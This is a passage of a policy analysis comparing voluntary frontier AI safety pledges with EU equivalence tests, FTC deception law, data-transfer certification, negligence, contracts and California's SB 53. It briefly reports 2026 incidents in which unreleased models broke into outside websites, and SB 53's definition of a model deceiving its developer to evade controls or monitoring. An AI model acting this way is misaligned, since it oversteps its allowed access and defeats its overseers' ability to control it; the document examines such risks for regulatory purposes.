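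On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version without this commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the recommendations are more demanding. For example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their products and the theft of their model weights will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against helping people make known chemical and biological weapons.

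Anthropic may now also justify going ahead with a model partly by comparing its risks with those of competitors' models. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it.

In its announcement, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation in a statement that appears in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

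*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now regard every developer's safety commitments as worthless. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic has a reasonable case on the merits. A pause by one company might achieve little if four or five others were close behind. The new version also gives outsiders information they can use, including risk reports every three to six months and a roughly annual third-party review of whether the company followed its own procedures. The old promise, though dramatic, would have been hard for outsiders to check.

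None of this would reassure an examiner. A promise to stop matters most when competitors keep going, because that is when stopping puts a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. If the company is right that no developer can keep such a promise alone, a regime of separate promises cannot produce a pause, however sincere the companies are, but a law that applied to all of them might.

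It is less clear that Anthropic broke the Seoul pledge, which it has not renounced. Signatories may change their approach if they explain the change publicly, as Anthropic did. The Seoul text also lets companies define their thresholds by "other relevant risk factors", which could arguably include what competitors are doing. But a company that measures its risk against the rest of the industry can stay below its own threshold while the total risk keeps rising.

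### The same change at other developers

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their commitments to pause. Those three and Anthropic were among the six companies whose policies covered both halves of the Seoul promise in December 2025. The index does not assess the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

| Developer | Policy in June 2026 | What loosens the commitment |
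|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | The company may weigh its risks against competitors', with approval from the board and the trust if this is a major factor |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | The company may adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other developers' models |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Reviewers judged that it had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions |
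| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Reviewers judged that it had backslid; the 2025 version promised to stop development if Meta could not mitigate a critical risk |

To use its clause, OpenAI has to acknowledge the change publicly, show that the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An examiner might accept these conditions, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them, and its leadership can overrule its internal safety advisory group, subject to oversight by a board committee.

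xAI was more casual from the start. Its framework of August 2025 allows that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a benchmark has identified, and does not name anyone who decides.

In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. None of the companies offered to pause first, and the Future of Life Institute notes that their support applies only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

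There is also some evidence of restraint without a pledge. In April 2026, two months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities and gave it only to selected organisations. An equivalence test could use such evidence, but it shows only what one company did with one model. That is weak grounds for crediting the American regime with the decision, or for assuming that xAI would have made the same one.

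An examiner who certified the United States in January 2026, partly because its developers had promised to stop at dangerous thresholds, would have relied on a promise that Anthropic dropped the next month. Anthropic then issued two more versions of its policy by the end of April. Even with annual rechecks, the certificate could have been out of date for most of the year.

### The European car makers' agreement

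Frontier AI companies have had only three years to keep their pledges. Other industries have tried similar arrangements for longer, and there is good data on two of them.

In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised the European Commission that its members would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars sold in the EU to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, a quarter below the 1995 average of about 186 grams. The Japanese and Korean associations soon made matching promises for 2009. In return the Commission held off proposing a law, but warned that it would propose one if the industry failed.

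This was strong for a voluntary agreement, with a single numerical goal, a deadline, an intermediate target and an explicit threat. From 2000 an EU law also required governments to collect data on the cars sold each year, so nobody had to rely on the manufacturers' own accounts of their progress.

The industry met the intermediate target for 2003 and then fell behind. By early 2007 the Commission had concluded that the manufacturers would miss the final target, and announced that it would legislate. New cars sold in 2008 averaged about 154 grams, a little over two-thirds of the promised cut. Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 then set a binding average of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015. Each manufacturer had its own target, based on the weight of its cars, and faced fines of up to €95 per excess gram on every car if it missed that target. The average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years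 early, and to about 120 in 2015.

The regulation does not explain all of the improvement, because high fuel prices, a recession and new car taxes also pushed buyers towards smaller cars at around the same time. The figures come from laboratory tests, which manufacturers became better at passing. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that cars on the road exceeded their official emissions figures by less than 10 per cent in 2001 and by about 40 per cent in 2015. The law got manufacturers to meet the target, but a good part of the improvement was therefore only in the test results.

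The voluntary agreement achieved something and gave the Commission several years of data for designing the law, but the EU took eleven years to get from the promise to a binding rule.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies in Canada and then the United States responded with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management practices on pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. The American trade association made taking part a condition of membership. The programme had no outside inspectors at first and no explicit sanctions for members that fell short.

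Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) by comparing members of the association with other chemical companies, allowing for differences in size and type of production. Their data, for 1987 to 1996, came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American plants have to report their emissions of listed chemicals.

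King and Lenox found that members polluted more than comparable non-members to begin with and improved more slowly while the programme was running. They suggest that companies with poor environmental records could join, benefit from the better reputation and do little, because the association did not punish them for it. The study cannot rule out that the programme helped with things the register does not measure, such as emergency planning, or that members would have done even worse without it. The association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

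### What carries over to frontier AI

The chemical study is the weaker guide. The chemical industry had many companies, most of them unknown to the public, so a poor performer could hide behind the programme's reputation. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen important developers, and journalists, researchers and rivals watch each of them. When Anthropic changed one policy, newspapers reported it within a day. This attention probably explains some of the difference in Wang and colleagues' scores between the famous developers and the less prominent signatories.

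But this attention reaches only what outsiders can see, such as a missing framework or a deleted clause. Few people outside a company can tell whether it properly tested a model for biological weapons risks, or whether it raised the risk threshold after seeing the result. Concern for its reputation therefore gives a company a stronger reason to publish a respectable framework than to follow it when that becomes inconvenient.

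The car agreement is a closer match. The association had about a dozen members, all household names, and the public could see the results, but they still missed the target. The agreement set one average for the whole association, so a manufacturer that lagged could hope that the others would make up the difference. The AI pledges are better designed here because each company answers for its own framework. They are worse in that they have no agreed numerical target, and no government has said when it will legislate if the companies fail. A manufacturer that sold smaller and less powerful cars than its rivals risked losing customers to them, and Anthropic made essentially the same argument in February 2026.

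Waiting is also more dangerous with frontier AI than it was with cars. When the car makers missed their target, the EU passed a law and the industry caught up, after some years of extra emissions. Frontier AI rules are supposed to prevent accidents that a later law could not undo, so a club that took eleven years to discover that a member's developers were not keeping their pledges would find out too late.

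In both histories, the data used to check the pledges came from separate laws. King and Lenox could test a voluntary programme only because an American law required every plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. The Commission could tell that the car makers were falling short because another law made governments collect the figures. No one has ever had data of this kind for checking a frontier AI pledge. The reports that developers now owe under Article 55 in Europe and new state laws in the United States may eventually supply some. That could make it possible to check the pledges properly for the first time, but it would also make it harder to say whether the companies were keeping a promise or obeying a law.

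## How a voluntary pledge can acquire legal force

Anthropic was free to drop its promise to pause because nothing in American law held the company to it. Some promises are harder to abandon. If a company advertises a safety test that it never ran, the government can investigate, and if it promised the test in a contract, the customer can sue. Commitments therefore range from voluntary to binding, and the EU's Code of Practice lies in between, because companies may decline to sign it but must still meet the duties it explains.

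How much legal force a pledge has depends on who can act when the company breaks it and what the company loses by withdrawing it. As written, the White House and Seoul pledges give nobody a right to act, and a company can withdraw without legal consequences. Consumer protection law, a certification scheme like the one for transatlantic data transfers, negligence law and contracts could each change that to some degree.

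### Deception law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business conduct. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) explained what it looks for in a deception case:

- The company said something, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead consumers. The FTC does not have to find anyone who was actually misled.
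- The consumers who would be misled are acting reasonably. If the company aimed its statement at a particular group, such as doctors, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC presumes this for express claims and generally treats claims about safety as material.

Suppose a developer's website says that, before each release, outside experts test whether the new model can help with biological weapons, and the developer then releases a model that no outsider has tested. The FTC would have a good case because the statement was specific, concerned safety, and was false. It would not matter that no law required the tests or the statement.

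Most of the White House pledge would be harder for the FTC to use. The agency generally does not pursue exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, or honest opinions whose basis consumers understand. A promise to "invest" in security or "prioritize" research is close to these categories. But when a company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" argued that the phrase was harmless puffery, the FTC disagreed because the rest of the company's advertising was grossly exaggerated too. A developer that surrounded a vague pledge with confident claims about its safety record would take a similar risk.

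Another difficulty is that customers may never see the promise. The companies made the Seoul pledge at a summit of governments, and few people read a safety framework before subscribing to a chatbot. A developer could argue that its threshold for biological risk never affected anyone's purchase. The FTC could answer that it presumes express claims to be material, and that banks and hospitals buying AI systems may well read these documents. The outcome would probably depend on where the company had repeated the promise, because a sentence in a sales brochure is much better evidence of influence on buyers than the same sentence in an annex to a framework.

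The most serious limit is that a company may change its promise. Deception law covers misleading statements, and a company that announces a weaker policy and then follows it has told the truth about the new policy. The FTC has objected to some retroactive changes. In 2004 it took action against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, for applying a looser privacy policy to personal information that it had collected under a stricter one. But a promise to hold back a dangerous model concerns models that do not exist yet. A developer that drops the promise before building such a model usually has nothing comparable to the customer data that Gateway had already collected. Anthropic announced its change in February 2026, so a deception case based on the change alone would be weak.

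The penalties also depend on whether the company is already under an FTC order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally gets an order, often lasting 20 years, that tells the company to stop, and it can seek fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it, about 9 per cent of its revenue the year before. The EU AI Act caps fines on frontier developers at 3 per cent of turnover. But a developer with no FTC order against it would face much less risk of a fine from the FTC than from the EU.

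In an equivalence test, deception law would mainly improve a pledge's marks for legal force and for supervision and sanctions, because it gives a public authority a reason to investigate a broken promise. It would do little to improve the pledge's content, since the company still writes the promise. It might even make the content worse, because precise promises are easier to enforce and lawyers will advise companies to write vague ones.

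Deception law would probably not turn a pledge into FATF's "enforceable means", because the regulator must be able to impose a penalty for the specific failure alone. To punish a developer for skipping a promised test, the FTC would also have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem by directly banning certain false statements about safety.

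### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is now using this authority on the two most prominent signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency opened its investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies. The subpoenas followed the series of incidents in which unreleased models broke into outside websites.

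The subpoenas run to more than 50 pages each (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). They cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. The marketing materials matter most for pledges because they would show what the companies told customers about safety. On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It has sent similar demands to people at other AI companies without naming them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

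An American official could present this to an examiner as proof that the United States supervises its developers. It is evidence that the FTC can compel them to hand over information, which the government's testing centre cannot do. But subpoenas come before any lawsuit, and the FTC has not accused either company of breaking the White House or Seoul pledge. The investigation may lead to a case about chatbot advertising, or to no case.

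The FTC's neutrality as a supervisor is also in doubt. Curi writes that the focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, a group set up to deal with AI. An examiner would want to know whether the agency would be equally tough on a developer on good terms with the White House.

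In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on how Section 5 applies to AI companies, including to their "explicit and implicit representations" about what their systems can do. That would be a useful basis for enforcing safety pledges, but the proposal is aimed at companies that secretly distort a model's answers for ideological reasons. The FTC also argues in it that federal law overrides Colorado's AI act where the two conflict. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) notes that the statement was not final.

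States can bring deception cases too. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. If federal enforcement lapsed after an election, the states could continue, and an examiner could reasonably give the American regime some credit for that.

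### Three schemes for transatlantic data

The FTC's power over false promises has already been part of an EU equivalence test for privacy protection. The United States has no general privacy statute like the EU's, so the country as a whole could not easily pass. Since 2000 the EU and the United States have instead agreed on three successive schemes in which American companies promise to follow privacy principles and the FTC can punish them if they don't.

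Under the first, Safe Harbor, a corporate officer sent the US Commerce Department a letter that described the company's privacy policy, said how the company would verify its own compliance, and named the public body that could hear claims against it. Once the department had the letter, the company could receive personal data from the EU. The promise was now public and specific, so breaking it was a deceptive practice. The European Commission said that signing up was voluntary, "but the rules are binding for those who sign up".

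By September 2013, 3,246 companies held a Safe Harbor certificate, and the Commission found that a significant number of them did not fully comply with the principles. The FTC had promised to give priority to complaints referred by EU governments, but most of the cases it brought were against companies that claimed a certificate they did not have or had let lapse. Such breaches are the easiest to prove, because the FTC only has to check the list of certified companies. The Commission concluded that Safe Harbor could not continue as it was, but it did not revoke the scheme, partly because revoking it would have hurt the member companies.

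EU courts have since struck down two of the schemes.

| Scheme | In force | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 2000–2015 | The Commission had not found that US law or international commitments ensured adequate protection, and US security requirements overrode the principles |
| Privacy Shield | 2016–2020 | US surveillance law allowed more access to data than EU law considers necessary and proportionate, and people in the EU had no adequate body to complain to |
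| Data Privacy Framework | 2023 to present | Still in force, with an appeal lodged against it |

Neither judgment rejected voluntary certification in principle. In *Schrems*, the Court of Justice required that authorities be able to detect and punish breaches of a self-certification scheme, but it did not decide whether Safe Harbor met this condition. It struck the scheme down for other reasons, many of which concerned the American state. Companies had to disregard Safe Harbor's principles where they conflicted with national security rules. The Commission had made no finding about any American rules that limited this, and the FTC could not handle complaints about intelligence agencies because its powers covered only commercial disputes.

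The 2020 ruling on Privacy Shield was also based on surveillance. The United States responded in 2022 with an executive order limiting what its intelligence agencies may do and a new Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints about them. *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795* (2023) accepted these changes and approved the Data Privacy Framework. The commercial part still works much as before. A company certifies to the Commerce Department, must be subject to the FTC or the Department of Transportation, and must renew its certification every year.

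The decision also shows how an examiner can treat gaps in a set of promises. The privacy principles do not specifically address fully automated decisions, which EU law restricts. The Commission reasoned that a company in the EU would usually make such decisions and so would be under EU law anyway. It also cited a 2018 study that found no evidence of certified companies normally making such decisions with the transferred data, and American statutes on credit, housing and employment that give people some protection. It judged "the foreign system as a whole", including the promises, the binding laws around them and the evidence of what companies did. An examiner could take the same approach to frontier AI, for instance by counting American export controls towards the protection of model weights.

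Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament and board member of France's data protection authority, challenged the decision in a personal capacity. The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed the case on 3 September 2025 (Allioui, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). It confirmed that the United States ensured adequate protection "at the time of adoption", according to King & Spalding's *Framework Intact, For Now* (2025). The Court of Justice, however, had said in 2015 that a court must also take account of what happened after the decision. If a court reviewing an AI certificate considered only the date of adoption, it could uphold the certificate even after developers had dropped the promises behind it.

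Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, and the case appears to be still pending. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. In the first two, Latombe disputes that the Data Protection Review Court is independent and that it was properly established by law. The others concern the bulk collection of data without prior authorisation, and the president's power to change the purposes of that collection in secret. None challenges the companies' self-certification, so even if Latombe wins, the judgment might reveal little about how the Court of Justice views promises that the FTC enforces.

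American companies have kept joining. The Commerce Department expected about 4,575 organisations to certify themselves under the EU framework and its British and Swiss counterparts, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Renewal of EU Data Privacy Certifications* (2026), which summarises a June notice. This is an estimate for all three arrangements, not a count of members, so it is only roughly comparable with the 2013 figure.

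### What an AI version would look like

A government that relied on pledges could copy this design fairly cheaply. It would publish one set of principles for frontier developers, covering testing, risk thresholds, security and incident reports. Developers would choose whether to certify that they follow the principles. A senior officer would sign each certification, and a public list would name the participants. The FTC or a similar body would treat a breach as deception.

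The scheme would strengthen voluntary commitments on more of the five criteria than deception law does alone. Content would improve because the government, rather than each company, would write the text, so a developer could no longer raise its own risk threshold after a bad test result. Legal force would improve because the promise would be explicit and clearly dated. Supervision would improve if the government checked the certificates and kept the power to remove a company. PolicyRisk notes that the Commerce Department publishes the reason whenever it removes a company from its data list, whereas no one does the same for the Seoul signatories that never published a framework.

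A company can leave the data framework, but it must keep applying the principles to the personal data it received as a member for as long as it holds that data. An AI scheme could similarly require a developer that leaves to keep applying the principles to any model it trained or released while certified. That would give the scheme some legal force, but the developer could still leave before training its next model, which is likely to be more dangerous.

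Legal force would not automatically improve results, as Safe Harbor showed. Anyone can check whether a company's name is on a list, but checking whether it properly tested a model for biological risks takes technical staff and access to the model. If the FTC had to do this without help from the government's AI testers, it would probably repeat the Safe Harbor pattern of punishing false claims of certification and missing serious breaches.

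The largest difference from data protection is in coverage. Personal data from the EU flows freely only to companies on the list, so a company that stays off it gets less European data, and Europeans are less exposed to that company. A frontier model from a developer outside the scheme can still harm people in other countries, so an AI club could not safely ignore companies that didn't sign, the way the EU could with data.

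### Negligence

Someone harmed by a company's carelessness can sue even if the company never promised anything. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, whether its carelessness caused the harm, and what the harm cost. To decide what counts as reasonable care, courts often look at what other companies in the industry do.

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford explains how a pledge can enter the law. Companies may begin by promising a safety practice, which others then adopt and experts come to regard as good. A court can then use the practice as a yardstick even if it is not universal. Wildeford relies on work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who describe three situations in which a developer might be liable: it carelessly develops a model that, for example, creates a damaging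 computer worm; its AI system pursues goals in harmful ways; or it fails to put reasonable safeguards in place against malicious use.

Unlike every other route, negligence law can reach a developer that never signed a pledge. If most leading developers test for dangerous capabilities before release and one does not, a victim's lawyer can cite the others' testing and pledges as evidence of negligence. The pledges would not bind the company, and it could argue that its own approach was just as careful.

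Custom can also help a careless industry. Most of the leading American developers have loosened their promises to pause, so a developer that pressed ahead with a dangerous model could argue that its rivals would have done the same. Courts do not have to accept this defense. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and most tug owners had not yet supplied them. The court held the owners responsible anyway, because an entire industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. But a judge would need some confidence to reach the same conclusion about frontier AI, because experts still disagree about which precautions work.

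The main weakness of negligence law in an equivalence test is that it applies only after harm. A developer that skips its safety tests pays nothing if no harm results, whereas the Court of Justice expects breaches of the rules to be identified and punished. The harm could also be more than any company could pay for. Causation would be hard to prove, particularly if a terrorist had used the model along with several other sources of information. In the United States, the law also varies by state, so the same conduct could be negligent in one and acceptable in another.

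Negligence law therefore adds to coverage, and to sanctions when someone has been hurt and can prove the cause. It provides no supervision, and its content is unclear because a developer learns what the law required only when a court decides, perhaps years later. An examiner might treat it as a useful addition to other rules but probably would not accept it as a substitute.

### Contracts and procurement

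A pledge gains the most legal force when a company makes it in a contract. A bank that buys access to a model can require the developer to report security incidents within five days, run certain tests before each update and allow audits. If the developer fails to do so, the bank can end the contract or claim damages without proving that anyone was misled. The FTC may also act on a breach, because its 1983 letter says that failing to perform services promised by contract can be deceptive.

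Contracts can also extend a promise from one company to the next. Under the Data Privacy Framework, an American company that processes data for a European one must have a contract that limits what it may do, and its contract with any subcontractor must guarantee the same level of protection. A cloud provider could likewise refuse to rent chips to any developer that did not accept a list of safety duties. This would be a private version of the rule that Trager and colleagues want governments to impose on data centres.

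A pledge written into a contract protects the parties to that contract. A bank that licenses a model, for example, may care about leaks of its own data and not at all about whether the model helps someone make a pathogen, and the possible victims have no say in the terms. The parties can also waive or renegotiate a term whenever they both want to. Because most of these contracts are confidential, a foreign examiner would have trouble finding out what they require, let alone whether companies comply.

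Governments are larger customers and have stronger remedies. A government could refuse to buy from developers that have no safety framework, or make the framework a term of the purchase. Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The Justice Department has used the act against contractors it accused of exaggerating their cybersecurity. The rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle such a case. A developer that sold a model to the Pentagon and lied about how it protected the weights could be liable under the same act.

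The US government has already used purchasing to influence how models behave, though not to reduce severe risks. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Their contracts were to make a vendor pay for removing its model if the agency ended the contract because the vendor had broken those terms. Similar clauses could cover testing and incident reports. But as the order shows, a government can also use purchasing for goals other than safety, and it can change its requirements after the next election.

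Contracts help most with two of the five criteria, legal force and sanctions. They can also make a pledge more precise. Coverage depends on who sells to whom, and a developer that relied on millions of individual subscribers could avoid customers who demand such terms.

Data protection law suggests how an examiner would see this route. The directive that governed Safe Harbor let companies send data to a country without adequate protection if there were sufficient safeguards, such as contract clauses. This exception covered individual transfers and did not mean that the country's protection was adequate. A club could likewise accept contracts for particular developers without certifying the country where they work.

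### A developer that signs nothing

A hypothetical American developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP in its own data centre and sells access through its own website. It has signed no pledge, published no safety framework and taken no government contract, and its advertising mentions only speed and price.

The FTC would find no false statement about safety to act on. Under its 1983 letter, selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose, but a chatbot can answer questions well even if its weights are badly protected. An omission is deceptive only if it makes something misleading, and the FTC has said that leaving out a fact consumers would like to know does not always do so. The agency can also act against "unfair" practices without a promise, but it must then show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, which they cannot reasonably avoid and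 which the benefits do not outweigh. That test is hard to apply to a model that mainly endangers people who have never used it.

A certification scheme would leave this developer off its list. Contracts would not bind it to safety terms either, unless it needed something from a company or government that insisted on them. Negligence law might worry its investors, but it would apply only if an accident occurred.

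In October the Super Intelligence Force announced what Curi describes as an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately and fix them. The mandate would fill the largest gap in the pledges, and it would apply whether or not a developer had signed them. However, a task force cannot create a penalty by announcing a duty, so a developer that ignored the mandate could be punished only if Congress had already given some agency the power to do so. With such a power in place, the mandate would be a binding rule, but its force would not come from the pledges.

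A developer that has made no pledge would still have to comply with the EU AI Act as soon as it offered its model in Europe. An examiner comparing the two regimes would have to decide how much this difference matters when there may be no such developer. Nearly all the leading American developers have now promised something, and each promise gives the FTC, a customer or a court a possible basis for holding the developer to it. But making pledges enforceable also gives companies a reason not to make them. Companies with poor records could join the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme because membership required little of them. If frontier AI pledges carried real penalties, careless developers would be the most likely to stay out, unless membership brought a benefit they needed, such as the access to European data that led thousands of American companies to make privacy pledges.

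## Narrow statutes: California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

The FTC has little to enforce against a developer that has promised nothing, and three American states have tried to close that gap with statutes. California was first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. New York enacted a similar law that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. All three laws require the largest developers, including any that never signed a pledge, to follow practices that the leading developers had already adopted voluntarily, above all publishing a safety framework.

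### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has two tiers of developers. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

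Every frontier developer must:

- publish a short report with each new model, covering its intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models;
- refrain from punishing certain employees who report dangers.

A large frontier developer must also:

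- write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year;
- summarise in each release report its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the Office a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months;
- make no false statements about whether it follows its framework.

"Catastrophic risk" means only a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

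The duty to follow the framework is the main advance on the Seoul pledge. If a developer promises in its framework to run biological tests before every release and then skips them, California's attorney general can seek a penalty without showing that the promise was likely to mislead consumers, which the FTC would have to show.

But the developer still writes the framework and chooses its own risk thresholds. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including those thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and the security of model weights. The developer can loosen a threshold if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause was therefore compatible with this part of SB 53. A developer could also loosen a threshold, release a model and explain the change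 afterwards, as long as it did so within the 30 days.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
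- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A thief could therefore copy the weights of the most capable American model without triggering a report, if nobody was hurt. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report the same theft.

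SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a falsified test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed the group. "Illusion" is too strong for the employees who do qualify, because once they show that their disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

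The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would be breaking the law but would not face this penalty.

The statute gives no start date for these duties, so under California's usual rule they began on 1 January 2026. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) confirms that the law "took effect this year". CSIS gives a start date of January 2027, which is when the state's first annual reports fall due.

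### What the legislators left out

SB 53 sets no safety standard for models, requires no outside audits and gives the state no power to stop a release. SB 1047, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. According to CSIS, legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to retain an outside evaluator, but removed the requirement before the bill was final.

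There is a reasonable case for starting with narrow statutes. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, argues that technology is changing too fast for prescriptive rules and that mandatory transparency should come first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a division of labour in which companies design the safeguards and disclose the evidence, because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better rules.

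SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a laboratory, demand test data or examine a model. The EU's AI Act does not let the European Commission inspect a laboratory either, but the Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself. An examiner following *Schrems* would find that, apart from whistleblowers and tips from the public, California depends on what developers report about themselves.

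SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act on internal use. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers models that a developer is still testing. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and the developer's quarterly summaries cover only those risks. An examiner should count this in SB 53's favor, since several of the 2026 incidents began inside developers' test environments.

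### The equivalence clause inside SB 53

SB 53 also contains an equivalence test for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The document need not require reports to California. Once a developer declares to the Office that it will follow the federal standard, meeting that standard counts as meeting California's reporting rules, and failing to meet it violates SB 53. The Office must revoke the designation if the federal document stops qualifying.

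The clause covers only incident reporting, so no federal document could replace the safety framework or the release reports. It also covers only federal documents, so a report filed with the EU's AI Office would not satisfy California, even though the EU's deadlines are shorter for most incidents.

Under SB 53, federal guidance can take the place of California's reporting duty, although such guidance usually binds nobody. Once a developer declares that it will follow the guidance, California can treat a departure from it as a breach of state law. The developer may withdraw its declaration, but California's reporting duty then applies again. The White House and Seoul pledges have no such fallback. A country that relies on pledges could borrow this design by letting developers choose between a pledge and a statute, and applying the statute to any developer that leaves the pledge.

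New York and Illinois have versions of the same clause. New York also requires developers that use the federal route to send it copies of their reports. In Illinois the state agency "shall" designate qualifying federal documents, while the agencies in California and New York may choose whether to do so.

A separate Illinois bill, introduced in February 2026, went further. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer whose safety protocol was substantially similar to what the bill required could satisfy one of the bill's main duties by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Illinois would then have accepted a European standard as equivalent to its own and given a voluntary European code legal force in the state.

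### New York and Illinois

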